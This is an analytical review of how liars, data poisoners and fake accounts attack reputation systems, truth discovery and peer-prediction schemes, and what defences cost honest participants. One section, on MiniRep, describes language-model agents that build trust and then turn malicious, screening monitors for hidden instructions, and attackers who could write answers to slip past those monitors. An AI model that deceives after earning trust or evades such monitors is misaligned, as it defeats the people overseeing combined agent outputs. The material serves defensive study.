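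Suppose a voter answers 95 minor questions correctly and lies on 5 important ones. The voter's score is 95%, which gives a log-odds weight of 2.94. Voters with 60% reliability each have a weight of 0.41, so the liar can outvote seven of them.

The five lies barely lower the liar's score. Suppose the organiser adds one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to every record to avoid infinite weights. The liar then has the weight of eleven of the 0.6 voters just before the first lie, and of just under seven after the fifth. Even after sixty lies in a row, the liar would still outweigh any one of those voters.

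### Lying only while trusted

In many reputation systems, the organiser accepts reports from sources whose reputation is above a fixed threshold and ignores the rest. Radanovic and Faltings prove that a liar can do unlimited harm to any such system. The liar sends useful reports while below the threshold and harmful ones while above it, so the organiser accepts only the harmful ones.

For example, suppose the threshold for accepting a report is a reputation of 0.5, and each useful report raises a sensor's reputation by 0.1 while each harmful one lowers it by 0.1. A sensor at 0.45 sends a useful report, which the organiser discards, and rises to 0.55. It then sends a harmful report, which the organiser accepts, and falls back to 0.45. If the sensor repeats this for 1,000 reports, the organiser accepts 500 harmful ones and none of the useful ones.

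The proof assumes very little about the update formula. If steady good reports push a reputation towards its maximum, the liar can always get back above the threshold. Each time they do, the organiser loses at least some fixed amount, so the total loss grows without limit. But the liar must know which side of the threshold they are on and be able to produce a useful report on demand.

The organiser could close this loophole by scoring only the reports that count. But then nobody who fell below the threshold could ever return, including honest people who had been unlucky.

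In Radanovic and Faltings' pollution simulation, the "Cover" strategy is closest to the voter with 95 minor questions. Malicious sensors reported honestly for 1,000 hours. After that they lied only when nitrogen dioxide was above 35 parts per billion and their reputation was at least 0.5, reporting about 10 instead. Cover was one of three strategies that defeated the Beta system's fixed threshold. The Beta system's actual losses were often larger than the theoretical worst case for Radanovic and Faltings' own method, which uses influence limits, the proven remedy from the third view.

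Much of the liar's power comes from being able to react. In the two-voter example from that section, the liar raised the long-run error rate above the honest voter's 10% by waiting for the honest voter to make mistakes.

A liar who must fix every vote in advance can't raise the long-run error above 10%, as *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* notes. *Optimal Adversarial Policies in the Multiplicative Learning System with a Malicious Expert* (Etesami, Kiyavash and colleagues, 2020) shows that such a liar does about as well by lying every time as with any cleverer schedule.

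This is an argument for hiding reputations from voters, but a liar who knows the formula and eventually learns the correct answers can still calculate their own score. Hiding reputations also deprives honest voters of useful feedback.

### Camouflage against truth discovery

A liar can build up trust and use it selectively, even though truth discovery has no fixed threshold. Miao, Li and colleagues (2018) designed such an attack on the Dawid-Skene model in *Attack under Disguise*.

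Malicious workers who contradict the honest workers on every question fail because the model gives them very low reliability. In Miao and colleagues' attack, malicious workers instead agree with the majority on questions where they can't change the result. For example, if honest workers split nine to one, a malicious worker votes with the nine and gains reliability. That reliability then adds weight to the worker's false vote on a question where honest workers split five to four.

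The attacker finds the best mixture by maximising the number of changed answers plus the malicious workers' estimated reliabilities. The attacker alternates between running EM on all the votes, to see what the organiser would conclude, and adjusting the malicious votes in whichever direction increases the total. In the main version, the attacker knows the organiser's method and every honest vote.

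Miao and colleagues tested this on three sets of real labels, with malicious workers making up 3% to 27% of the crowd:

| Task | Questions | Honest workers | Honest labels per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a smile is genuine | 2,134 | 64 | 8.3 |
| Whether two products are the same | 8,315 | 176 | 3 |
| Whether a tweet is positive | 1,000 | 85 | 20 |

With 27% malicious workers, the attack changed nearly half of the answers about smiles. Two malicious workers, labelling 250 faces each, changed more than 10% of those answers (over 213). On the tweets, the attack never changed more than about 2% of the answers. Having twenty labels per question probably explains much of that resistance, but the tweets may also have been easier to judge.

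These percentages measure how much the results changed after the attack, not how accurate they were. Some of the changed answers about smiles may have been wrong before the attack, so errors may have risen by less than these percentages. The evidence that malicious workers could disguise themselves is more direct. When they made up 5% of the crowd, the model rated them as highly reliable compared with the honest workers.

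*Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (Fang, Sun and colleagues, 2021) extended the attack to numerical answers. The attacker chooses values that move the organiser's estimates as far as possible, while staying within the range of the honest values to avoid looking like an outlier. They attacked CRH and a similar method, the Gaussian truth model, with 5% to 30% of workers malicious. The data were 50,000 simulated values, 7,000 ratings of emotion in short texts, and about 937,000 temperature forecasts.

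With 10% malicious workers, CRH's average error on the emotion ratings rose to 93.69. This error is a squared distance, so the typical shift was about 9.7 points on a scale from −100 to 100. That is a lot, given that each targeted text had only one malicious rating and ten honest ones. If all eleven had counted equally, the malicious rating would have had to differ from the honest average by more than 100 points to move the result that far. The malicious workers had more influence because they gave up on some targets and rated those normally, which earned them more weight on the others. When 20% of workers were malicious, they ended up with higher weights than the honest workers.

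An attacker who sees only some of the honest values does less damage, but in most cases still does more than one who submits random or extreme values.

### Two defences against poisoning

Fang and colleagues propose two defences. In the first, the organiser sorts the values for each question, splits them into four or five groups, takes a weighted average of each group, and uses the median of those averages as the estimate. Because the values are sorted, the median with five groups is the average of the middle group. The other four-fifths of the values affect the estimate only through their position in the order, so the organiser discards most of the information that honest voters reported.

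The second defence removes the workers whose absence would change the estimates most. It performed better, but the organiser has to know that an attack is under way and how many malicious workers there are. It can also remove accurate workers, since those with high weights have a large influence on the estimates too.

Both defences reduced the error substantially but remained vulnerable when many workers were malicious. With 30% malicious workers, the median still left a squared error of 14.57 on the temperature forecasts, or about 3.8 degrees. The evidence that either defence protects against liars comes only from tests. Fang and colleagues prove how well their search finds influential workers, but they don't prove that those workers are malicious or that the remaining error is small.

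Other work covers a wider range of attacks. Miao and colleagues' companion paper, *Towards Data Poisoning Attacks in Crowd Sensing Systems*, considers attacks on particular results and attacks that make the results less accurate in general. Tahmasebian and colleagues (2020), in *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning*, classify the known attacks and compare how well different truth discovery methods withstand them. *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing* (2023) drops the assumption that the attacker knows the organiser's method, and lets malicious workers choose which questions to answer.

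*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* offers a defense that tries to detect large groups of possibly cooperating liars from how pairs of voters' answers vary together. Its evidence is also experimental. *RDPP-TD* (2025), a reputation-based scheme for data that people collect on mobile devices, lists poisoning and collusion among the threats it faces.

### What the remedies cost honest voters

**Forgetting.** The organiser can make old votes count for less, for example by moving a reputation 15% of the way towards each new result. Five lies in a row then bring a perfect score below one half. But the score now depends mostly on about a dozen recent votes. If an honest voter is right 80% of the time, their score will often drift between 69% and 91% by luck alone, which moves their log-odds weight between 0.8 and 2.4.

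*MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a recent-quality score that falls faster than it rises. The score moves 30% of the way towards a worse result but only 8% of the way towards a better one. If each vote scores 1 or 0, one lie lowers a voter's score from 0.90 to 0.63, and it takes sixteen correct votes to recover.

Honest mistakes get the same treatment. Under this rule, a voter who is right 90% of the time has an average score of 71%, and one who is right 80% of the time averages 52%. A liar who lies once in twenty votes averages 84%, better than either of them. The rule punishes frequent errors, and this liar's errors are rare. (MiniRep grades quality on a continuous scale, so the effect there is probably smaller.)

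The threshold proof still applies to both remedies. With a threshold of one half, a liar needs one useful report for each lie under the 15% rule, and three or four under the 30% and 8% rule. That slows the harm but doesn't limit the total.

If reputation is weighted by stakes, so that each important question counts as much as a hundred minor ones, a liar who voted correctly on all 95 minor questions falls to 49% accuracy after one important lie. But an honest voter who got 90% of the same minor questions right would fall to 44% after one important mistake. The organiser also has to know in advance which questions are important.

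Stakes matter even for influence limits, because the original limit adds up errors as if every question were equally important. A liar could therefore offset harm on important questions with help on minor ones. The organiser can fix this by multiplying each score by the question's stake, as a fraction of the largest stake. The proof still works because a reputation still can't fall below zero, and it now limits the harm weighted by stakes. However, newcomers have to wait much longer to gain influence. The honest rater in the earlier example gained full influence after twelve ratings, but would need more than 900 if those ratings were on questions with a hundredth of the largest stake.

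**Random checks.** If the organiser verifies a random tenth of the questions, there is a 41% chance of catching at least one of the five lies. One error does little damage to a long record, but excluding anyone who fails a check would be far too harsh. Within 100 questions, it would exclude 63% of honest voters who are right 90% of the time. Random checks have a proven guarantee only when the organiser uses them to update influence limits. Forgetting and faster loss have no such guarantee.

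### MiniRep and agents that turn malicious

MiniRep applies several of these remedies to language-model agents that answer the same question and then combine their answers. Its most useful addition is that the organiser examines each answer before counting it, so a good record isn't enough to get an answer counted if it looks bad.

A small language model estimates whether each answer is correct, and the organiser combines this estimate with how much the agents agree. A second model looks for signs of manipulation, such as instructions hidden in the answer or false claims that everyone agrees. If the two together flag an answer, the agent's weight on that question falls by a factor of roughly 100,000, and the agent is heavily restricted for the next three questions. The organiser also caps the combined weight of agents that run on the same underlying model. None of this requires verified answers,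 so the reputations can be no more reliable than the models that check the answers.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues tested groups of ten agents, three of them malicious. In the two versions most relevant here, the malicious agents behaved honestly for 30 programming tasks. In one version, they then attacked on every remaining task. In the other, only some attacked at a time, chosen according to MiniRep's current scores. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over four choices of which agents were malicious.

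| Method | No attack | All three attack after task 30 | Only some attack at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal votes | 83 | 46 | 80 |
| Beta, which never forgets | 79 | 76.5 | 78.5 |
| Moving average, which forgets | 79 | 78 | 77.8 |
| EigenTrust, which weights good results minus bad ones | 79 | 79.3 | 80.3 |
| MiniRep | 79 | 81.5 | 81 |

Reputation weighting greatly improved accuracy when all three agents attacked. Under equal votes, three copies of one wrong program did a lot of damage, probably because honest agents rarely write identical programs. With reputation, even Beta, the slowest to react, kept most of its accuracy. These attackers never became honest again, so their scores fell and stayed down. A liar who alternated between honest and false votes would be a harder test.

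MiniRep beat the best rival in five of the eight individual comparisons, tied in two and lost one. It won by only one to three percentage points, which is weak evidence with 100 tasks, especially as MiniRep scored higher under attack than without one. When nobody attacked, counting all votes equally beat every reputation method in the table by four points.

MiniRep looks much better on competition mathematics. Across 112 combinations of agents and attacks, it averaged 62.0%, compared with 54.4% for Beta, the next-best method. But its lead over Beta was even larger without an attack, at 11.5 points. Attacks lowered MiniRep's score by 4.8 points and Beta's by only 0.9, so MiniRep's advantage here comes mainly from choosing better answers rather than from resisting liars.

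The screening can also restrict honest agents. On the mathematics problems, it flagged about 9% of harmless answers and caught only about 35% of malicious ones. If those false alarms fell at random, an honest agent would spend about a quarter of its time under restriction. The screening also depends on having enough content to examine. A mathematical solution or a program can show signs of error on its own, but the organiser can check a bare "yes" only against the question and the other votes.

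Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained the screening models on examples that included both kinds of attack in the table, so those results don't show how MiniRep would handle a new way of building up trust. MiniRep did hold up on mathematics against two attacks that were not in the training examples, but these altered individual answers and did not involve building up a reputation. The tests also left out attackers who know the screening models and write their answers to get past them, and there is no proven limit on the harm such an attacker could do.

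## Can one person pose as many voters?

Suppose sixteen people vote and one of them has ten accounts. The organiser sees twenty-five voters, and that person casts 40% of the votes. Most of the guarantees above depend on how many voters are dishonest, and each fake account counts as a voter. Peer prediction stops rewarding honesty when half the crowd reverses its votes. Jagabathula and colleagues' limit on spoiled questions rises with the number of colluders, and the protocol in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* limits the damage from each malicious user. If accounts are free, one person can open enough of them to make up half the crowd, or nearly all of it.

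Some researchers look for voting rules under which a person gains nothing by creating extra accounts. They have partly succeeded, and every rule that works uses information from outside the ballots.

### Fake accounts and fresh accounts

*The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) gave its name to the use of many fake identities and asked when a computer can tell that two remote accounts belong to different people. Without a trusted authority, the only way to show that two accounts are distinct is to have them do something together that one participant couldn't do alone. For example, the organiser could give each account a different puzzle that takes a computer one minute to solve, and require both answers within the same minute.

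An attacker with a hundred times the computing power of the weakest honest participant can still pass as a hundred people. If the organiser tests the computing power of different accounts at different times, the attacker can reuse the same computer and open any number of accounts. Letting members vouch for newcomers doesn't help much either, because if three members are enough to admit someone, an attacker with three accounts can admit as many more as they like.

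Douceur concludes that a large system without a trusted authority can't realistically meet the conditions for keeping Sybil identities out. An organiser who checks passports acts as that authority, so the result doesn't apply. Some systems rely on an authority implicitly, for example by treating each internet address as a different participant. Such systems lose their protection if the rules for assigning addresses change.

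A liar can also use accounts one after another. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a woman who told false stories in an online support group for eating disorders. When the members found out and banned her, she joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then another.

Their model pairs people at random in each round. Two people who cooperate earn 1 each. Someone who cheats a cooperator earns 2, and the victim loses 1. If names are permanent, members can welcome newcomers and punish known cheats. If people can change names freely, a cheat can earn 2, take a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer every time.

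The remedy is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Suppose established members cheat every newcomer for one round. A member who cheats and then changes names gains 1 now but loses 2 in the next round, by earning −1 instead of 1. Cheating therefore lowers the member's expected payoff as long as the member is more likely than not to stay for another round.

These dues apply to honest newcomers too. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large community where a few people are malicious or make occasional mistakes, no equilibrium produces substantially more cooperation than the one that imposes dues on newcomers.

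The Influence Limiter imposes a form of these dues by giving new raters little influence at first. Christiano's protocol gives newcomers full trust, so a banned user who returns under a new name is trusted again and counts as one more malicious user in the bound.

### Why symmetric reputation fails

Many reputation systems start from a network in which members state how much they trust one another. PageRank, for instance, scores a web page by how often a surfer would visit it if they followed random links and occasionally jumped to a random page. Such a rule is symmetric if it uses only the pattern of links, so that renaming the members doesn't change their scores. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric rule can stop people from improving their rank with Sybil identities.

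The proof works by copying the network. Suppose Vic ranks below Wen. Vic opens a fake account for every member and links the fakes to one another just as the real members are linked. The combined network has two identical halves. Swapping them changes only the names, so a symmetric rule must give the fake Wen the same score as the real one. Vic, who owns the fake Wen, now ties with someone who used to rank higher. A symmetric rule can prevent this only by giving everyone the same score.

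Copying a whole network takes many accounts, but Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, gives a stronger version of the theorem that holds even if the attacker may add only one. According to Hopcroft and Sheldon (2008), in *Manipulation-Resistant Reputations Using Hitting Time*, a page can often triple or quadruple its PageRank score by exchanging links with one partner page, because the random surfer keeps returning to it.

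An asymmetric rule treats some members differently from the start, usually because the organiser trusts them. One of Loiseau's two examples is the max-flow rule, in which each link can carry a limited amount of trust and a member's score is the largest amount that can flow to them from a trusted starting member. If Vic's incoming links can carry 3 units in total, no account that Vic creates can score more than 3, because all its trust has to come through those links.

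Vic can still gain rank under max-flow by withdrawing trust from members whose scores depend on that trust. PathRank, the other example, prevents this by scoring each member on the length of the shortest chain of trust from the starting member. Everyone ranked above Vic has a shorter chain than Vic's, so that chain can't pass through Vic, and Vic can't break it.

These guarantees cover only Vic's best single account. Vic could run a thousand fake accounts that each score 3, and their weights would add up to 3,000, so the organiser also has to limit the total. *DSybil*, by Yu, Shi and colleagues, describes a method called SumUp that limits the total using flows through a social network. It accepts roughly as many fake votes as there are friendships between honest users and the attacker's accounts.

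Even that can be too many. If everyone has ten friends and an attacker takes over one account in a thousand, the attacker has about one friendship for every hundred members. Yu and colleagues point out that often 1% or fewer of honest users vote on any one item, so the fake votes could equal or outnumber the honest ones.

Hopcroft and Sheldon try to limit the gain from fake accounts, accepting that there may be some. In their rule, a walker follows random links and restarts with, say, 15% probability at each step. A member's score is the probability that the walker reaches them before restarting. Fake accounts help only by giving the walker more places to start. If an attacker adds 9,000 fakes to 1,000 real members and the walker can start anywhere, the attacker's score is at least 76%. The fakes don't raise that score if the walker starts only at known members.

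*Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) proposes stricter requirements than Cheng and Friedman's for networks whose members do work for one another, such as file-sharing networks.

### The argument from random guessers

Verified answers also break the symmetry, because a record of being right is harder for an attacker to copy than a pattern of trust. With enough accounts, though, some will be right by luck.

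If an attacker opens 1,000 accounts that answer yes/no questions by coin flip, about one of them will have a perfect record after ten questions. It takes twenty questions to get down to one perfect record with a million accounts, and thirty with a billion. Until then, the organiser can't distinguish a lucky guesser from an expert with the same record, and must either risk harm from the guesser or ignore what the expert knows.

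After k questions, n guessers leave about n/2^k perfect records. An organiser who wants to keep the total harm below c therefore has to wait for roughly log₂(n/c) questions before trusting anyone. Resnick and Sami use random guessers to prove a general lower bound. Any system that keeps harm below c against n identities must, in the worst case, discard information of order

log(n/c)

from each genuine rater. The Influence Limiter's loss is of the same order, so its slow start is a necessary price. The bound also means that no useful system can withstand unlimited identities, because it would have to ignore everything that genuine raters say.

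Large but finite attacks are much more manageable because the number of questions each honest rater must answer grows only logarithmically with the number of guessers. If there are a thousand times as many guessers, each honest rater must answer only about ten more questions.

### DSybil

Yu and colleagues designed DSybil for sites such as Digg, where readers voted for news stories they found interesting. DSybil uses other readers' votes to recommend stories to one reader, Alice. She then reports whether the stories were good, and DSybil adjusts its trust in each voter accordingly.

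To stop fake accounts from building up trust easily, DSybil increases trust only when Alice needs more help. If the voters she already trusts give her enough guidance, nobody gains trust, not even honest voters. So, as with the Influence Limiter, an account gains little by voting for stories that were going to succeed anyway.

Even under the worst possible attack, the expected number of bad stories that Alice reads is at most of order

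D log M.

M is the largest number of fake accounts that vote on any one story. D is the smallest number of honest voters who together voted for a large share of the good stories, such as 60%. Yu and colleagues prove that this bound is the best possible, up to a constant factor.

D tends to be small on real sites because a few enthusiasts vote on a huge number of stories. If five of them together cover 60% of the good stories, D is at most 5. If 10,000 people each voted for a different ten-thousandth of the stories, D would be 6,000 and the bound would be useless.

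Yu and colleagues tested DSybil on a year of data from Digg. They assumed up to 10 billion fake voters on each story, against an average of 1,239 honest ones. About 12% of the recommendations were bad if the attack began as soon as Alice joined, 6% if she had already used the system for a day, and 4% if she had used it for a month.

The figure of 10 billion comes from a loose limit on M. When the votes on a story pass a threshold, such as a billion, DSybil requires every voter to solve a one-minute computing puzzle each week. A week has 10,080 minutes, so one computer can support about 10,000 accounts, and an attacker would need about a million hijacked computers to keep 10 billion accounts voting.

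DSybil, which Yu and colleagues describe as a defence against unlimited Sybil identities over time, is consistent with Resnick and Sami's result. Its bound on bad stories grows without limit as M grows, so M has to be finite, and it doesn't keep the harm below a fixed c. Both results contain a logarithm of the number of fake accounts, but they assume different things about honest people. Resnick and Sami's lower bound describes the worst case for each genuine rater. DSybil relies on a few prolific voters supplying most of the useful information, so it has to go through the slow process of learning whom to trust only about D times.

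DSybil would have more difficulty with a vote on a question of fact than with recommending stories on Digg. Alice wants some good stories and doesn't mind missing others, so DSybil never has to settle a disputed one. An organiser who must decide whether a particular app is malware can't recommend a different app instead. Like the Influence Limiter, DSybil would also need verified answers and voters who stay long enough to build a record.

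### Truth discovery with approval rates

When the organiser has no verified answers, a voter's history elsewhere may help. *RCTD* (Jin, Gong and colleagues, 2024) uses approval rates from crowdsourcing platforms, the share of a worker's past jobs that clients accepted. Clients hesitate to reject work, which inflates these rates, so the method uses only how workers rank against each other. It also gives lower scores to workers with short records. A worker with 9 approvals out of 10 gets 0.76, while one with 180 out of 200 gets 0.86.

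RCTD then runs a version of CRH, the loss-based method from the first view, with a penalty when the ranking of workers by weight differs too much from their ranking by approval rate. Jin and colleagues tested it on four sets of real labels with simulated Sybil accounts added. One attacker controlled all the fake accounts, which gave the same answer 90% of the time. The table gives the average percentage of correct results. Of the three methods, only TDSSA, an earlier method for detecting Sybil accounts, uses test questions with known answers.

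| Share of Sybil accounts | CRH | TDSSA | RCTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.1 | 89.2 | 89.8 |
| 20% | 86.1 | 87.1 | 89.0 |
| 40% | 69.5 | 83.8 | 86.8 |
| 50% | 54.3 | 82.6 | 82.8 |
| 60% | 43.3 | 79.8 | 76.6 |

RCTD does very well for a method that uses no correct answers, but the test favours it. Jin and colleagues had to simulate the approval rates. They based each honest worker's rate on that worker's true accuracy and each fake account's rate on the crowd's average, so the best honest workers tended to start ahead of the fake accounts. They also tuned two of the method's settings to maximise accuracy under attack, which an organiser without correct answers couldn't do. An attacker who first earned excellent approval rates on easy jobs would be a much harder test.

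Once Sybil accounts are a majority, a few known answers are worth more than the approval rates, as the last row shows.

### Combining several reputation scores

An organiser can also keep several scores for each account, chosen so that faking one damages another. In *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing*, Prost (2026) analyses when this makes manipulation unprofitable, and mainly proposes judging each account by its lowest score.

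Suppose one score counts endorsements and another measures trust traced from known members. Each batch of fake endorsements raises an account's endorsement score by 3 points but lowers its trust score by 1, because the endorsers have no links to anyone reputable. If the organiser uses the lower of the two scores, an account that honestly scores 50 on both gains nothing by cheating, since its lower score falls with the first batch. If the organiser averaged the scores instead, every batch would add 1 point, without limit.

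Unbalanced accounts can still gain something. For example, an account that starts with scores of 40 for endorsements and 60 for trust has 55 for both after five batches, so its lowest score rises by 15 points.

Prost proves a general result for cases like this, where every trick changes each score by a fixed amount and has a fixed cost. If some mix of tricks raises every score by more than the mix costs, the attacker's net gain has no limit. Otherwise, it is at most the gap between the account's highest and lowest honest scores, which is 20 points in the example.

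Judging by the lowest score doesn't prevent cheating if the set of scores is badly chosen. If careless members vouched for the fake accounts, both scores would rise and cheating would be worthwhile unless the accounts were expensive enough. Daily limits on each account's activity have the same weakness, because an attacker can open more accounts. Prost concludes that such limits work only if identities have a cost.

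In simulations with invented data, networks of fake accounts and collusion rings lost rank once they cheated more than a little. But honest accounts' ranks also matched their quality less closely, partly because the system judges an honest person with one weak score by that score. Real scores don't respond linearly to manipulation, and Prost has not built the system, so nobody knows how well it would work against attackers who invent new tricks.

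### The price of making accounts scarce

A fee is the simplest way to make accounts scarce. It works well with influence limits. If a new account can do at most 0.01 of harm, the fee only has to exceed what that harm is worth to an attacker. But Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee also keeps out honest people who would gain little from joining or can't afford it. Registration could require effort instead of money, but a slow form wastes everyone's time, and Yu and colleagues note that attackers can repost CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles meant to stop automated sign-ups, on their own websites for visitors to solve.

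A deposit is less of a burden on honest members because they get it back. In Prost's design, the deposit is reputation. An existing member vouches for a newcomer by staking some of their own reputation, which they lose if the system penalises the newcomer for running fake accounts or colluding. Each member can vouch for only a few people a year. Someone has to decide who is guilty, and a mistaken guilty verdict punishes both the newcomer and the member who vouched for them. Newcomers who know no members may also struggle to find a sponsor.

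An organiser can avoid charging anyone by picking a few trusted members and letting trust spread outwards from them, as in the max-flow rule. These members gain a lot of power over whose votes count, and honest newcomers with few links to them get little weight. Prost mentions researchers in small fields as likely victims. The protection also depends on honest members refusing to befriend fake accounts.

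Proof of personhood gives each person one account. Ford and Strauss propose "pseudonym parties", where people meet in person and each receives one online persona, which need not reveal their name. Friedman and Resnick suggest a certifier who gives everyone a single identifier for each community and uses encryption to keep it separate from their real identity. Members could stay anonymous, but a banned member couldn't come back.

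Such a scheme is hard to run for millions of people. According to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, trusted certification is the only approach that could eliminate the attack completely, but in practice someone has to check people manually or in person. The certifier must also find and cancel lost and stolen identities. Even a perfect certifier can't stop people from selling their votes, and an attacker who buys a thousand real people's accounts can do as much damage as one who creates a thousand fake ones.

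## Do people respond to the rewards as predicted?

In peer prediction, an honest equilibrium is a forecast of how people will behave, and it can be wrong. Voters may not understand the payments, may expect others to lie, or may find an easier way to earn the same money.

### A game with Halloween candy

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested the prediction on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In the main experiment, 1,988 people played 861 games in groups of three or four. Players imagined trick-or-treating at a house that was equally likely to be type A or type B. Both types gave out M&M's and gummy bears, but M&M's made up 20% of the candies at type A and 70% at type B. Each player privately received one candy and reported its kind to a clown. The instructions said that players could claim either kind and that the clown couldn't check.

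The same group played 20 or 30 rounds. Players couldn't talk, but they saw a summary of what the others had claimed in earlier rounds. On top of a dollar for taking part, each player earned a bonus equal to their average payment per round. Under the simplest rule, the payment depended on the claim of one other player, chosen at random:

| | Other player claims M&M's | Other player claims gummy bears |
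|---|---|---|
| Player claims M&M's | $1.50 | $0.10 |
| Player claims gummy bears | $0.30 | $1.20 |

If the others are honest, a player does best by being honest too, and earns $0.91 a round on average. But if everyone always claims M&M's, everyone earns $1.50 a round.

The researchers then tried to make this kind of agreement less attractive. First, they made the two prizes for matching equal. Next, they used a rule for groups of four that let any member of a unanimous group gain by switching. Finally, they cut the pay for unanimity to $0.15.

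| Payment rule | Pay if all are honest | Pay if all give one answer | Games that settled on one answer | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unequal prizes | $0.91 | $1.50 or $1.20 | 46% on M&M's | about 5% |
| Equal prizes | $0.98 | $1.50 | 36% on gummy bears | under 4% |
| Gain from breaking unanimity | $0.90 | $0.80 | – | none |
| Low pay for unanimity | $0.50 | $0.15 | under 2% | none |

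When the prizes were equal, players chose gummy bears because these were slightly more common (55% of candies). Some wrote afterwards that they had done this deliberately. The last two rules stopped most groups from coordinating, but didn't make the players honest.

Another 411 people played alone for a flat $0.90 a round. Two thirds of them were honest throughout, although it did not increase their pay.

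A single claim doesn't reveal a player's strategy, since someone who receives M&M's and claims M&M's may be honest or may always claim M&M's. The researchers therefore fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each player follows one of a few unseen strategies and occasionally switches. Each strategy is defined by the probability of claiming M&M's after receiving M&M's and the probability of claiming them after receiving gummy bears.

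They used the EM algorithm to estimate four strategies for each payment rule, with 100,000 random starting points to avoid poor solutions. Under unequal prizes, one of the four was almost perfect honesty (0.99, 0.04), and another was almost always claiming M&M's (1.00, 0.99). They then worked out the most probable sequence of strategies for each player. A simpler method, which looked for the round after which all of a group's claims fitted an equilibrium, gave nearly the same results.

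Comparing whole games with individuals exaggerates the harm from peer prediction, because one liar is enough to make a game dishonest. If each player independently had a two-thirds chance of being honest, only 20% of four-player games would be entirely honest. Comparing individuals with individuals is fairer. Under the three peer-prediction rules for which the paper gives a figure, between 15% and 20% of players were honest throughout, compared with 67% under flat pay.

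### Objections to the experiment

Kong and colleagues reply that reporting a candy takes almost no effort, and that nobody told the players honesty was an equilibrium. A real organiser would have good reason to tell them. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, adds that playing many rounds together let people learn to coordinate, which an organiser could prevent. The flat-pay players also never saw anyone else's claims, so the payment rule wasn't the only difference between the groups.

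The rule with low pay for unanimity was also a weak test because lying reduced a player's expected pay very little. A player who received gummy bears and expected the others to be honest could expect 39 cents for an honest claim and 37 cents for claiming M&M's. Because the bonus was an average over all rounds, always claiming M&M's would lower it by only about one cent. Weak incentives are a less plausible explanation for the result under the rule that rewarded breaking unanimity. There, a lie lowered a round's expected payment by about 17 cents if the others were honest, but still no group settled on honesty.

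The objection about effort is a good one, because peer prediction is partly meant to make people look at questions they would otherwise skip. Gao, Mao and colleagues accept that peer prediction may suit tasks where honesty takes much more effort than lying. But if an organiser's voters already know the answer, they will probably be more honest for a flat fee.

### Tests of Bayesian Truth Serum

Most tests of Bayesian Truth Serum hide the payment formula. Researchers tell people that honest answers will earn them the most, without explaining why. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method" and points out that it doesn't matter whether a formula exists, as long as people believe the claim.

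Telling people that honesty pays best often makes them somewhat more honest. In experiments by Weaver and Prelec, people said which names they recognised from a list that included invented ones. Paying them for each name they said they recognised led them to pick more invented ones, but telling them that honesty paid best removed almost all of this effect. In another of their experiments, people who had to give real money donated 44% of their earnings. People asked only what they would give said 77%, or 47% if they had been told that honesty paid best.

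Barrage and Lee found a smaller effect when students voted on donating to a public good. In the vote, 40% said yes when the money was real and 81% when it was hypothetical. The promise lowered the hypothetical figure to 66%, and warning students about the temptation to give flattering answers worked just as well. Baillon and colleagues found that the promise made no difference to survey answers about health, well-being and languages, although it made people slightly less likely to accept a pre-selected answer. John, Loewenstein and Prelec surveyed working psychologists, and those given Bayesian Truth Serum incentives admitted to more questionable research practices than a control group did.

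Testing whether the payments themselves matter requires showing people their scores without making the promise. Weaver and Prelec did this in one experiment, and participants claimed to recognize fewer invented names as it went on. Lehmann considers this weak evidence. Frank and colleagues tempted people to lie about coin flips and dice, and found that adding scores to the promise made little difference.

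The promise that honesty earns the most can also be false, because it is true only if other people are honest and the method's assumptions hold. Lehmann cites a study in which honest participants would not have earned the most. People who discover this may stop believing what organisers tell them.

Trials of other payment rules are mildly encouraging. The Peer Truth Serum slightly improved peer grading in a real class and the answers online workers gave about themselves. Ezra Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 people for forecasts and paid some of them for matching the forecasts of a separate group of highly skilled forecasters. Those paid for matching were significantly more accurate than those on flat pay, and about as accurate as those whose pay depended on the real outcomes. But the skilled forecasters' own pay depended on real outcomes, so this was hardly a test of peers scoring one another.

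After reviewing more than 25 mechanisms, Lehmann calls the evidence that they make people more truthful "limited and generally weak" and doesn't recommend using them yet in science, policy or business. The evidence is weak partly because most of the rules are too complicated to explain to participants, which makes them hard to test. Lehmann also notes that, according to a correction, the crowd predictions in the NFL study mentioned earlier were slightly worse than those of media experts, not better.

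### Voting on an irrelevant feature

The multi-question rules are supposed to make blind agreement unprofitable. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, show that voters can get around this by basing their answers on something they can all see, such as an essay's length or an item's number in the list. The proofs for the rules don't cover this because they assume that a voter's only information about a question is an impression of the right answer.

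In the earlier even-odds example, honest voters are right 80% of the time and the organiser subtracts agreement across different questions. Now a coalition votes "yes" on even-numbered items and "no" on odd-numbered ones.

| Everyone's strategy | Agreement on the same question | Agreement on different questions | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Always "yes" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
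| "Yes" on even numbers | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

The coalition's ballots look exactly like those of infallible experts and earn the same payment. Kong's determinant mechanism has the same weakness. The determinant for these votes is 0.25, so the coalition earns 0.0625 on average, nearly eight times the 0.0081 that honest voters earn.

A coalition that votes by item number can earn more than honest voters even when it is a minority. If the coalition is a fraction g of the crowd and everyone else is honest, comparisons between the two groups earn nothing on average. Coalition members then earn 0.50 × g and honest voters earn 0.18 × (1 − g), so the coalition does better once it exceeds 26% of the crowd. If looking at a question takes effort worth 0.05 points, the threshold falls to 19%.

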